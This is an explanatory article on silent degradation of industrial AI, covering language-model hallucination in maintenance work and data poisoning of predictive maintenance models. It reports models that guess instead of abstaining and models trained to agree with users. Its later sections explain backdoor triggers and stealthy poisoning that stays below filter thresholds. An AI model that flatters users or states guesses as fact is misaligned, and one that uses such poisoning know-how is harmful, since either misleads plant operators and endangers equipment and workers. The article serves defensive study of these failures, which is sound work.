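# Silent degradation of industrial AI through hallucination and data poisoning, and why it is hard to detect

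## Where AI is used in industry and what silent degradation means

Factories, utilities and power grids use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict when machines will fail, watch for unusual readings, advise operators and draft maintenance procedures. Some of these systems are fairly small models that work on sensor readings. Others are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary prose. Either kind can undergo silent degradation, a loss of accuracy or reliability that continues while every routine indicator of the system looks normal.

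Silent degradation can start when a language model states something false, or when false entries get into the data that a model learns from or looks up, whether an attacker planted them or someone mistyped a number. Ordinary changes in the plant can have the same effect. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers, describes changes that degrade deployed models as common. The review covers machine learning in general, so it gives no rate for industry.

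### From the sensor to the operator

Centrifugal pumps move liquid through petrochemical plants, power stations and water networks. *Short-Horizon Predictive Maintenance of Industrial Pumps Using Time-Series Features and Machine Learning* (2025) lists vibration, temperature, pressure and electrical current as the key signals for judging the health of such rotating equipment. Suppose a water utility runs a pump whose bearing is slowly wearing out. A worn bearing vibrates more, so the utility has fixed a vibration sensor to the housing, and an AI model estimates from its readings how many weeks the bearing has left.

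The reading reaches that model through operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the usual arrangement in its 2023 guide to OT security. The sensor sends its measurement to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs the local process and can adjust a valve or motor in response. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system in the control centre polls the controller at fixed intervals (NIST's examples are 5 and 60 seconds). It shows the value on the operator's screen, raises an alarm if the value leaves its permitted range, and sends it to the historian, the plant's data archive. The AI model reads the historian and returns an estimate, which a planner or operator uses to decide whether to order a new bearing.

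The model receives a number that several devices have sampled, scaled, labelled and stored, rather than measuring the bearing itself. A mistake at any of those steps produces a number that looks like any other in the archive. The SCADA alarm cannot catch a wrong estimate of remaining life, because it only checks whether vibration exceeds a limit.

How does the model get from vibration to weeks? *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026) describes a common method. Engineers choose a health indicator, fit a trend to its history, and extend the trend until it reaches a level that counts as failure. With invented numbers for the pump, vibration stands at 3.0 millimetres per second, has been rising by 0.1 a week, and means failure at 7.0:

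remaining life = (7.0 − 3.0) / 0.1 = 40 weeks

If something in the data leads the model to estimate a rate of 0.05, the answer becomes 80 weeks. Both answers are believable for a pump bearing, so a planner who sees only one has no reason to object. Real models often fit an exponential curve instead of a straight line, but the sensitivity is similar.

Engineers use the Purdue model, a layered map of industrial networks from the 1990s, to describe where such systems sit. The table adds the pump to the version in the December 2025 guidance on AI in OT from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies.

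| Level | What sits there | In the pump example | Typical AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Vibration sensor, motor | Source of training data |
| 1 | Local controllers | PLC | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection |
| 2 | Local supervision | SCADA system, operator's screen | Early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | Historian | Predictive maintenance, recommendations to operators |
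| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Work orders, manuals, purchasing | Language models and AI agents, analysis of exported plant data |

Predictive models thus usually work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, but the boundary is looser than the table suggests. A language model in the business network can read exported pump data and draft a work order, which a technician then carries out at level 0. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical refinery that goes further and asks a language model for the pressure setting of a distillation column. The model returns a figure that seems plausible but departs from safety norms, which strains the equipment.

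### The basic terms, applied to the pump

**Ground truth** is the real value or outcome used to check a model's output. For the pump, it is the actual condition of the bearing, which the utility learns by opening the pump or letting it fail. Both are expensive. Good maintenance makes ground truth even scarcer, because if the crew replaces the bearing at week 30, nobody finds out whether it would have lasted until week 40. *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (2025) notes that a model can learn its health indicator from direct measurements of degradation where they exist, and otherwise has to find a trend in unlabelled data. In *Hidden Markov Model-Based Remaining Useful Life Estimation of Rolling Bearings*, Ksoulos, Bourdalos and colleagues (2026) trained their method on two bearings run to failure and tested it on a third. They call the result adequate but conservative, which is encouraging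 for a feasibility study, but one test bearing cannot show how often the method would be wrong across a plant.

A **residual** is the difference between a measured value and the value a model predicts. If the model predicts vibration of 3.0 at the pump's current speed and load, and the sensor measures 3.4, the residual is 0.4. An anomaly detector is a model of normal behaviour that raises an alarm when residuals exceed a threshold. If the utility has set that threshold at 0.5, the detector does not raise an alarm. A small residual can mean that the bearing is healthy, or that the model's predictions have risen as the bearing has worn.

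**Hallucination** is a plausible but false output that a language model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for one author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. In the pump example, a maintenance assistant would be hallucinating if it wrote "regrease every 4,000 hours" into a procedure when the manufacturer's manual gives another interval, or none. If the bearing model at level 3 returns 80 weeks instead of 40, that is a prediction error, not a hallucination.

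**Data poisoning** is the deliberate corruption of data that a model trains on or retrieves. In retrieval, a system looks up stored documents and gives them to a language model as the basis for its answer. An attacker with write access to the historian could relabel records of worn bearings as healthy, and the next version of the model would learn that strong vibration is harmless. Chigullapally and colleagues give a similar example from quality control, in which false sensor data in the training set leads a model to pass defective products.

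**Contamination** is the wider term and covers any false entries in training or retrieval data, whether planted or accidental. A technician who files a bearing replacement under the wrong pump number contaminates the histories of two pumps, because one now appears to have a new bearing and the other appears to have run on its old one for an impossibly long time. CISA and ASD's ACSC use "poisoning" for both planted and accidental errors, referring to "intentional or inadvertent data poisoning". The two may have the same effect on the model, but they require different precautions, since access controls do little against an authorised employee's typing error.

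**Data drift** is a change in the distribution of a model's inputs. For example, the utility might pump warmer water in summer or run the pump faster to meet demand, giving the model combinations of temperature and vibration that were rare in its training data. This may or may not make its estimates less accurate.

**Concept drift** is a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome. Suppose the utility switches to a make of bearing that tolerates more vibration before it fails. A reading that used to mean 40 weeks now means 60, though the readings can look the same as before. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) separates the two terms this way, but *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) uses "concept drift" for both. It calls a change in the distribution of the inputs, p(X), virtual drift,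 and a change in the distribution of the outcome given the inputs, p(y|X), real drift. It adds that detecting real drift typically requires labelled data, which for the pump means records of how long bearings lasted.

### What makes the degradation silent

Conventional software tends to fail visibly. *Robust AI*, a textbook chapter on machine learning systems, contrasts a server that crashes and shows an error message with a car's vision system that keeps running while it mistakes a truck for the sky. For the pump, a crash would remove the estimate from the planner's screen. A failed sensor is often easy to detect too, because it produces a flat line, a gap or an impossible value that a range check catches, although a sensor that loses calibration over months may not be. An abrupt error is also hard to miss, since someone will call the maintenance team if the estimate falls from 40 weeks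 to 4 overnight. In silent degradation, the estimate counts down from 40 weeks to 39 and then 38, as expected, while the bearing has only 15 weeks left.

The false value can come from outside the model. *Robust AI* describes a fault at Facebook that occasionally returned a file size of zero for intact files. Decompression then failed, and entries went missing from the output database. Engineers found the fault very hard to diagnose because other computations returned the correct size.

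*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) offers a formal definition of degradation that transfers easily from hospitals to pumps. Let *f* be the deployed model, *m* a measure of its performance such as accuracy, *D*ₜ recent data with known outcomes, and *D*ᵥₐₗ the data on which the developers validated the model. The model has degraded when

*m*(*f*; *D*ₜ) < *m*(*f*; *D*ᵥₐₗ) − δ

where δ is the loss that the operator has decided to tolerate. Without known outcomes nobody can compute the left-hand side. The fallback is to compare the distribution of the model's recent outputs with their distribution at an earlier time, and to flag a change when the distance between the two exceeds a second threshold, ε. Degradation is silent when the inequality holds, no one has the outcomes needed to check it, and the outputs stay within ε of their old pattern. A utility with 200 pumps might see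 estimates spread between 20 and 100 weeks, just as last year, although many of them no longer match the bearings.

How far accuracy can fall before anything visible happens depends on the plant. *BALLAST* (2026) uses simulation to test a defence for industrial control systems that relies on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the process. When the twin's actuator parameters were off by the equivalent of a 10 percent loss of efficiency, its tracking error rose by 85 percent, from 0.048 to 0.089, but there was still only one violation in 50 runs. An operator who counted violations would have seen almost no sign of the larger error. Beyond a mismatch of about 15 percent, the model needed retraining. These results show that error can rise sharply with few violations, but they are limited evidence about any particular pump because the mismatch was simulated.

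Whether an error goes unnoticed also depends on who checks the equipment and how often. A utility that opens every pump once a year will catch errors that a utility relying on its dashboard will miss, even if both run the same model. The direction of the error matters as well. In a fictional assessment of predictive maintenance for a generator, CISA and ASD's ACSC name early replacement of equipment as one risk of faulty predictions. Staff can inspect a part that was removed too early, but if the model overestimates a part's remaining life, the worn part stays in the machine.

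### Whether it is wrong, whether it shows, and why

Discussions of failing models often conflate three questions: whether the output is wrong, whether the error has observable signs, and whether anyone can identify the cause.

The pump estimate is wrong if it differs from the ground truth, but whether anyone can detect the error depends on the available instruments and records. A monitor on the input data may raise an alarm when warmer water arrives in summer, even though the estimate is still good. If the utility changes its make of bearing, the estimate may be badly off without triggering the same monitor. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* that only some shifts in the data harm a model, and that telling when to retrain without labels is an open challenge.

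Finding the cause is even harder. Suppose the crew opens the pump and finds far more wear than the model predicted. A change of lubricant, a misfiled record or a tampered archive could each explain this. *What Changed?* (2026) argues that identifying the kind of change matters even when no attacker is involved, because a changed relation between inputs and outcome calls for retraining, whereas retraining when only the inputs have changed wastes labels and can make the model's confidence less reliable. If the archive has been poisoned, retraining on it would train the model on the attacker's data again.

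According to NSA, CISA, FBI and partners' *AI Data Security* (2025), gradual change more likely means drift, and abrupt, dramatic change more likely means that someone is trying to compromise the model. *BALLAST* builds the same assumption into one of its poisoning rules, which fires only on an abrupt onset and leaves slow divergence to the maintenance team. This rule of thumb is sensible in general, because equipment wears out far more often than it is sabotaged. But it is weak evidence about any single case, because an attacker who knows the rule can choose to act slowly.

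### Why hallucination and poisoning belong together

A language model that invents a grease interval and an attacker who edits a vibration record both produce a value with the right units, in the right field, and within the range an engineer would expect. The value therefore passes the checks that catch missing or impossible data. Chigullapally and colleagues write that poisoned training data for language models is often indistinguishable from legitimate data, and Kalai and colleagues include plausibility in their definition of hallucination.

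Hallucination and data poisoning differ in intent and in where they enter the system. Hallucinations are unintended, so the errors fall wherever the model's knowledge is thin, while an attacker who poisons data can target a critical pump in a chosen week. A hallucination arises when the model writes its answer, even if every document in the plant is correct. Poisoned data enters earlier, through the training set or the document store, and the model may then work exactly as designed on false data.

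Hallucination and poisoning also differ in how long their effects last, though a hallucination can become lasting bad data. A language model's wrong grease interval may change or vanish when the question is asked again, as the birthdays did. A poisoned training set affects the model every time it runs, until someone finds the bad records and retrains the model without them. But if a technician copies the invented interval into the maintenance record, it stays there, and the next model that trains on the record or retrieves it will receive a false entry with a date and a technician's name attached.

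## How language models put false statements into industrial work

Suppose a technician at the water utility asks a maintenance assistant how tightly to fasten the bolts on the pump's bearing housing. The manual gives 60 newton metres (N·m), and the assistant answers 80. It can make this mistake even if every document in its training data was correct, because of how developers train and score language models.

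### From likely words to a false torque value

A developer first trains the model to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Training adjusts the model to make this sum as small as possible:

loss = −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gave each word that actually came next. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Epistemic Stability* that training this way rewards probable continuations, whether or not they are correct in a particular case. Manuals nearly always follow "tighten the bolts to" with a number and a unit, so the model learns that pattern well, and it may also learn that bolts of this size usually take between 40 and 100 N·m. If it has not learned the figure for this pump, it spreads its probability over that range, and the software picks one value. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. Lowering it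 makes answers more repeatable but cannot supply a missing fact, so the assistant may answer 80 every time.

Why would the figure be missing? Kalai and colleagues answer by comparing two tasks, writing a true statement and judging whether a given statement is true. They prove that a model which does badly at judging must also do badly at writing:

err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

The left side is the share of the model's outputs that are false. On the right, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false answers, and δ is a measure of miscalibration that training tends to keep small. The term errᵢᵢᵥ is how often the model misjudges statements drawn from an even mix of true ones and random errors. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|.

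The pump has 100 plausible torque values, of which one is right. "I don't know" is also valid, so |V| is 2 and |E| is 99. A model with no information gives each value a probability of 1 percent, just below the cut-off of 1/99, so it rejects the true value along with the false ones and misjudges half of the mix. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 2/99, or about 0.98, and a model that guesses evenly among the 100 values is wrong 99 percent of the time.

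The same reasoning applies to facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in *Nature*, contrasts birthdays with country capitals, which models rarely get wrong because the training data repeats them often. Many facts about industrial plants are rare in the way birthdays are. The bearing housing torque for one pump may appear in a single manual, which the manufacturer may never have put online. Freeman and colleagues add that models tend to fill such gaps by analogy with related equipment, and a figure taken from a similar pump will look reasonable.

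Later training could teach the model to abstain when it lacks the figure, but the usual scoring discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If 80 N·m has a 30 percent chance of being right, guessing scores 0.3 points on average and abstaining scores none. If a wrong answer instead lost L points, a guess with probability q of being right would score q − L(1 − q) on average, which is positive only if q is above L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, the guess about the bolts would average −1.8, and the model should abstain unless its answer is more than 75 percent likely to be right.

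The *Nature* article shows the effect in two OpenAI models tested on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors by abstaining. A developer who picks models by accuracy would choose o4-mini, whose more frequent errors make it the wrong model for a maintenance crew.

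### Replies to the guessing account

Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes of false statements, but do not separate them by experiment. To complement their argument, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) sets out to separate the two by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model has about equally little knowledge in both cases, and only the honest answer differs. The distinction matters to a plant because loading the manual would fix missing knowledge but would not stop a model from guessing when the manual doesn't contain the answer.

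Some researchers doubt that hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of it on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues, by contrast, describe hallucination as a product of training and scoring rather than an inherent defect. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they define hallucination differently. Xu and colleagues count any departure from the true answer, apparently including "I don't know", whereas Kalai and colleagues do not treat abstaining as an error. A plant can tolerate a model that abstains much more easily than one that gives a wrong torque value.

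*The System Hallucination Scale* also points to human feedback as a cause. Developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people prefer answers that agree with them. If a technician asks whether a machine's noise comes from a misaligned coupling, that training makes the model more likely to say yes.

Changing the rewards helps but is easy to overdo. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a moderate reward for saying "I don't know" significantly reduces wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *KARL* (2026) finds that rewarding only right answers raises accuracy but eliminates abstention. When it used a fixed scheme of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, its models began to abstain too often early in training and never recovered.

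### How often strong models guess wrong

The *Nature* article reports a test of four leading models on SimpleQA. It gives their accuracy and a score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Accuracy minus this score is the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
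| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 have similar error rates, but Gemini answers more questions correctly, while Claude declines a third of them. These models date from 2025 and the questions are deliberately obscure, so the table is a poor guide to how often a current assistant errs on everyday plant questions. It better shows what models do when they lack a fact. A more accurate model isn't necessarily more likely to decline when it doesn't know the answer. According to the blog Live in the Future, the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded 57 percent accuracy for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the best result yet on its knowledge benchmark. On the questions it didn't answer correctly, the model still gave a wrong answer nearly nine times in ten instead of declining.

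*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on invented species names and told them they could answer "NA". Hallucination rates ranged from 0.5 to 92 percent, and GPT-5 correctly rejected 97.5 percent of the names. The same model gave wrong answers to 44 percent of the questions in SimpleQA, which are about real subjects. The tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but they suggest that a strong model may well reject a made-up part number and still give a false torque value for a real pump.

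### Maintenance procedures: fifty chances to be wrong

A procedure contains many values, and the crew needs all of them to be right. If each of n values is right with probability p, independently of the others, then the whole procedure is right with probability pⁿ. For 50 values at 99 percent each:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

About four procedures in ten would contain at least one error. For 95 percent of procedures to have no errors, the model would need to get about 99.9 percent of values right.

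Freeman and colleagues, who use the same formula, warn that errors in a language model's output are not independent, since one misread constraint can make everything that follows from it wrong. If each value still has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the average remains 50 × 0.01, or half an error per procedure, but the errors are concentrated in fewer procedures. Suppose the 50 values fall into ten groups of five, and each group is either entirely right or entirely wrong. The chance of a perfect procedure rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent, but a faulty procedure has at least five errors. In the extreme case, the language model misidentifies the pump in 1 percent of procedures and gets all 50 values wrong in each of them.

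Clustering can also lower the chance of a perfect procedure below pⁿ, as Freeman and colleagues write, but only if the cascade lowers the accuracy of later values below p. If every value stays 99 percent accurate overall, clustering can only raise this chance, which falls below 60 percent only if one error makes others less likely. The minimum is 50 percent, when no procedure has more than one error.

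Clustering also affects how easily an inspection finds errors. An engineer who checks five of the 50 values against the manual has a 90 percent chance of missing a single wrong value. If the model has used the wrong pump throughout, the first comparison with the manual will reveal the error. But an engineer who only reads the procedure for consistency may find nothing, because all the values belong to the same wrong pump.

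Freeman and colleagues tested whether better prompts could make such output more reliable. They ran each of five prompting methods 100 times on GPT-5 and had GPT-5 itself compare every result with the answer it gave to a plain prompt.

| Method | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add engineering descriptions to the sensor data | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Split the task among four specialised agents | 80 | 19 | 1 |
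| Add a glossary of abbreviations | 77 | 22 | 1 |
| Repeat until two successive answers agree | 75 | 18 | 7 |
| Extract the facts, then write from those alone | 34 | 25 | 41 |

The most successful method replaced bare entries such as "CHW-V-01, 100" with records that identified the device as a chilled water valve, gave its normal range as 20 to 80 percent open, and listed more than five minutes above 95 percent as a sign of a fault. The least successful method dropped requirements from the original prompt. When the researchers passed that prompt along with the extracted facts, this method won 8 of 10 trials.

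Supplying the missing facts understandably works best, but the perfect score overstates the benefit. The judge was the same model that wrote the answers, and it may have scored the longer ones higher. A human reviewer who looked at 20 of the sensor-data trials agreed that the answers had improved, but found the scoring rather lenient on wordy ones. Each method was also tested on a single fixed prompt, so 100 runs show how consistent the result is on that prompt but little about other tasks. The tasks covered a software project plan, a server outage and two air-conditioning faults, but no maintenance procedure. The judge rated answers as "better" without measuring an error rate, so these results can't be used to calculate p for the 50-value procedure.

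### Fault diagnosis: real steps in the wrong place

An obvious remedy is to give the model the official procedure and tell it to stick to that. In *DIAGFLOWBENCH*, Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the operator reports something the procedure does not cover. They turned 50 troubleshooting flowcharts from a manufacturer, averaging 31 steps each, into 1,676 scripted conversations. Half of these follow the flowchart. In the other half, the operator at some point mentions a symptom the flowchart has no branch for, names an undocumented fault or asks about something unrelated. The model's prompt contains the whole flowchart and an instruction not to suggest a step if nothing fits.

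On ordinary turns, the ten models named the correct next step 70.1 to 85.0 percent of the time. On turns that left the procedure, they made up a step 2.2 to 8.6 percent of the time. Much more often, they chose a step from the flowchart that the operator's report didn't justify. The researchers call this forced mapping, and its rate ranged from 15.7 percent for Llama 3.3 70B to 67.4 percent for Qwen3 30B. GPT-OSS 120B made up steps least often but still forced a mapping 43.1 percent of the time.

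Forced mapping is hard to catch because the usual check is whether the advice appears in the documentation, and it does. Models also did worst when the operator's words resembled the manual's. They recognised up to 98.5 percent of unrelated questions as unrelated, but tended to assign one of the flowchart's steps to a symptom it didn't cover. A technician who reports a new kind of pump vibration in the manual's vocabulary is therefore more likely to get bad advice than one who asks about something unrelated.

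The forced mapping was partly caused by the prompt, which told the models to suggest one step per turn. When the researchers rewrote it to centre on whether to abstain, forced mapping in the three best models fell to between 9.0 and 11.6 percent. Another language model did the scoring, and it agreed well but not perfectly with human labels. In the worst case, the disagreement would move a model's forced-mapping rate by 8.7 percentage points, too little to change the ranking. A bigger limitation is that the models tested include GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash but no frontier model of late 2026, so the exact rates may be out of date.

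One mistake also led to others. On the next turn, the models found the right step only 1.0 to 9.1 percent of the time. This probably overstates the problem for an experienced crew, because the scripted operators carried on after an error, whereas a real operator might object and correct the model.

*FactoryLLM* (Pulse, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on 30 questions about a factory vehicle and its control software, using about 600 pages of manuals. Every model scored above 0.88 out of 1 for groundedness, which measures how well the retrieved text supports the answer. The researchers had no reference answers, so they could not score whether the advice was right, and a forced mapping could score very well on groundedness.

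### Recommended actions: recognising a rule without reading it

Many plants already have rules that detect faults, and they want a model to suggest what to do about them. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) turned 118 engineer-written rules into 6,690 multiple-choice questions about 16 types of equipment, from boilers to pumps. Each question describes the sensor conditions that triggered a rule and asks which action fits, or which does not. They scored 29 language models by accuracy, averaged over equipment types.

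Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 73.6 percent, with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro within a point of it. Because so many questions come from the same few rules, the test contains only an estimated 130 independent observations, too few to rank these three models. Nine practitioners who tried a sample averaged 45.0 percent, so the models do reasonably well by human standards. But when questions had ten options instead of four, the leading model's score dropped to 59.8 percent overall and below 35 percent on questions about pumps.

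Another test reversed the comparisons in the rules, so that "above 80°F" became "below 80°F", and added "None of the above" as an option. The original action no longer followed from the conditions, but Claude Opus 4.6 still chose it 63.4 percent of the time. None of the eight models tested picked "None of the above" on more than 24.0 percent of questions. The models seem to match the general form of a rule to its usual action without properly checking the condition. Rewording the questions had a similar effect, and no model answered both the original and reworded versions correctly for more than 51.5 percent of them.

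In a plant, this kind of error would be most likely when a rule looks familiar but has one unusual condition. The test does not measure how often a model would invent an action, because the model only had to choose from a list.

### Controller code and errors that persist

Engineers can also ask a language model to write a PLC program. The compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language, but it cannot check whether a number is right for the plant.

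Suppose the controller should stop the pump when vibration exceeds 7.0 millimetres per second, and the sensor's maximum signal represents 20 millimetres per second. The model writes the program as if the maximum represented 10. The code compiles and runs, and it passes a test with the pump switched off because zero vibration still reads as zero. But every other reading is half the true value, so the controller will not stop the pump until vibration exceeds 14 millimetres per second.

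Code with a reversed comparison also compiles. If the program stops the pump when vibration is *below* 7.0, someone will notice at once, because a healthy pump will not run. But if an alarm requires several conditions at once, the only symptom of a reversed comparison may be that the alarm never sounds. The reversed rules in DiagnosticIQ give reason to doubt that a second language model would catch this error in review, although that study tested maintenance advice, not code.

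If the technician tightens one set of bolts to 80 N·m, the damage is limited to that job. But a false value saved in a setting, schedule or program keeps affecting work after the conversation ends. For example, if the manual calls for fresh grease every 2,000 hours and the model writes 4,000 into the maintenance schedule for all 200 pumps, each pump running continuously gets about two greasings a year instead of four. Across all the pumps, the utility misses about 400 greasings a year.

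The scaling error goes further still, since the halved readings also go to the historian, where other models can pick them up. The bearing model from the earlier example sees vibration of 1.5 rising by 0.05 a week, when the true figures are 3.0 and 0.1:

remaining life = (7.0 − 1.5) / 0.05 = 110 weeks

The right answer is 40. The bearing model did not cause the error, and nothing in its output shows that the controller program did.

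### Why fewer errors can be harder to notice

As language models improve, the mistakes that are easiest to spot tend to disappear first. This is implied by Kalai and colleagues' analysis, in which models learn regular patterns such as spelling and units well but keep failing on arbitrary facts. A weak model might give a torque in the wrong unit or one that would shear the bolt, while a stronger model might give 80 N·m when the correct value is 60 N·m. Tying the model to official documents has a similar effect, because it removes invented steps but can leave real steps in the wrong place.

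Reviewers also get less practice at catching errors as models become more accurate. If a model gets 99 percent of values right, about four in ten 50-value procedures will contain an error. At 99.9 percent, about one in twenty will, and an engineer who has checked a run of clean procedures may reasonably start to skim.

Whether a better model makes the plant safer depends on both how often the model is wrong and what share of its errors the reviewer catches. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model produces 1,000 values, 2 percent of them are wrong, and the reviewer catches three quarters of the errors. Five errors then reach the equipment. If a better model gets only 0.5 percent wrong, but its errors are so plausible that the reviewer catches just one in five, four still reach the equipment, even though the model makes a quarter as many errors.

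## How poisoned training data shifts a model, and how well filters find it

Unlike hallucination, poisoning always starts with false data. An attacker who wants the utility's bearing model to fail can alter the records it learns from without touching the model itself.

### What poisoning can aim at

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, distinguish three kinds of attack by their goal. An indiscriminate attack makes a model worse in general. Against the bearing model, it would make the remaining-life estimates less accurate for all 200 pumps. A targeted attack changes the output only in chosen cases, such as making one critical pump look healthier than it is. A trigger-based attack, or backdoor, lets the model behave normally until a particular signal appears in the input. For a maintenance assistant, the signal could be a phrase that nobody would type by accident.

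The attacker's goal largely determines whether accuracy figures can reveal the attack. If a targeted attack makes the model overestimate one pump's remaining life by 40 weeks, the average error across 200 pumps rises by only 0.2 weeks. A backdoor does not change the average if the test data lacks the trigger.

Attackers also differ in what they can alter. Some can change only the labels, such as the recorded date of a bearing failure. Others can change only the inputs, such as the vibration readings, so an engineer who checks the labels will find nothing wrong. Most backdoors need control of both the labels and the inputs.

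### Two problems, one inside the other

When the utility trains a model, it looks for the settings that best fit the data. The attacker looks for data that makes the best fit a bad one. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, write this as a two-level problem, which in simplified notation is:

attacker: choose P to maximise error(w\*, V)

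defender: w\* = the w that minimises error(w, D ∪ P)

Here D is the honest training data, P the poisoned points, w the model's settings, and V clean data of the kind the model will receive in use. The defender's problem is nested inside the attacker's because the attacker must work out the new fit after every change to P to know whether the change did any harm. An exact solution is usually too hard to compute, so researchers approximate it.

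The simplest model is an average. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 1, honest readings scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the model is the mean of 100 readings. An attacker could replace ten readings with 0.70, which is two deviations too low, or thirty with 0.85, which is one deviation too low. If the honest readings average exactly 1, the results are:

(90 × 1 + 10 × 0.70) / 100 = 0.97

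(70 × 1 + 30 × 0.85) / 100 = 0.955

The smaller changes do more harm because the attacker makes three times as many of them, each half the size. The damage is still modest. If the quantity were the pump's rate of wear, a value 4.5 percent too low would raise an estimate of 40 weeks to about 42.

The smaller changes are also harder to filter out. A defender who knows the true value could reject readings two or more standard deviations below it, which would remove all ten readings at 0.70 and about two genuine ones. Catching the readings at 0.85 requires a limit of one standard deviation, which also removes about 11 of the 70 genuine readings. Those 11 are all low, so the mean of the rest is about 1.04, nearly as far from the true value as the unfiltered mean of 0.955.

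In practice the defender does not know the true value and has to judge each reading against the poisoned data.

| | Ten readings at 0.70 | Thirty readings at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 100 readings | 0.97 | 0.955 |
| Standard deviation of all 100 | 0.168 | 0.143 |
| Distance of the false readings from that mean | 1.6 deviations | 0.7 deviations |

Genuine readings differ from the true value by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, so the thirty false readings look ordinary. They might still attract attention because they are identical, but an attacker could vary them slightly.

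### How filters choose what to drop

TRIM, a widely used filter, fits the model, keeps the points with the smallest errors, refits the model to them, and repeats until the selection stops changing. The defender must choose in advance how many points to drop. TRIM works well against crude attacks. If ten of the 100 readings were 0, they would pull the mean down to 0.90, but TRIM would remove them all because they would be the ten farthest from it.

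TRIM increases the error caused by the thirty false readings at 0.85, even if the defender correctly tells it to drop thirty. The false readings lie only 0.105 from the mean of 0.955, and about half of the honest readings lie farther away. TRIM therefore drops thirty honest readings and keeps every false one, which lowers the mean to about 0.915. Further rounds lower it until it settles at about 0.89. The error is then about 0.11, compared with 0.045 without a filter.

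SEVER, another filter, measures how strongly and in which direction each point pulls on the model's settings. It finds the direction in which these pulls vary most and drops the points that pull hardest along it. In the averaging example there is only one setting, and a reading's pull is proportional to its distance from the mean, so SEVER ranks the readings just as TRIM does. A third method, Huber regression, keeps every point but gives large errors less weight, so it does little about errors that are not large.

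Trusted-set methods judge the training data against verified records, rather than by a model that the same data has already shifted. DUTI, for example, uses a small set of these records and looks for the training points that most increase the model's error on them. For the pumps, the records could be readings from bearings that the crew has opened and measured. Eight readings would be too few, because their mean has a standard error of 0.15/√8, or 0.053, which is more than the shift of 0.045 that the defender is trying to find. The defender would need about 44 readings for the shift to reach two standard errors.

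### Stealthy attacks on regression models

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested such filters on regression models, which, like the bearing model, predict a number. They argue that a sensible attacker wants to stay hidden as well as do damage, because a defender who discovers the poisoning may discard the whole training set. Most earlier studies assumed that an attacker wants only to do as much damage as possible.

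The researchers assume an attacker who knows the training data, the type of model and how the defender trains it, but not which defence is in place. The attack is indiscriminate and can alter both inputs and outcomes. The attacker poisons up to 45 percent of the data, a share the researchers take seriously in industry even though it sounds far-fetched for most organisations. Plants tend to buy sensors and controllers from a few suppliers, so many devices share the same weakness, and an attacker who can compromise one can compromise others with little extra effort.

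The attack maximises a weighted score:

α × damage − (1 − α) × risk of detection

The attacker cares only about damage at α = 1 and mostly about hiding at α = 0.1. For a single false point with residual r from the clean model, the risk term is proportional to (r² − σ²)², where σ is the usual size of the clean residuals. The term is zero when the point lies exactly σ from the clean model, as the thirty readings at 0.85 do. The researchers had to rescale the two terms because otherwise the risk term dominated and the false points jumped from obvious outliers to inconspicuous values.

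The researchers used four public datasets covering loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and appliance energy use, each with 253 to 9,868 training records. They attacked linear regression on all four and small neural networks on two. None of the data comes from a factory. The researchers also split the data at random to rule out drift, so the results do not show how well a filter works when the plant is changing too.

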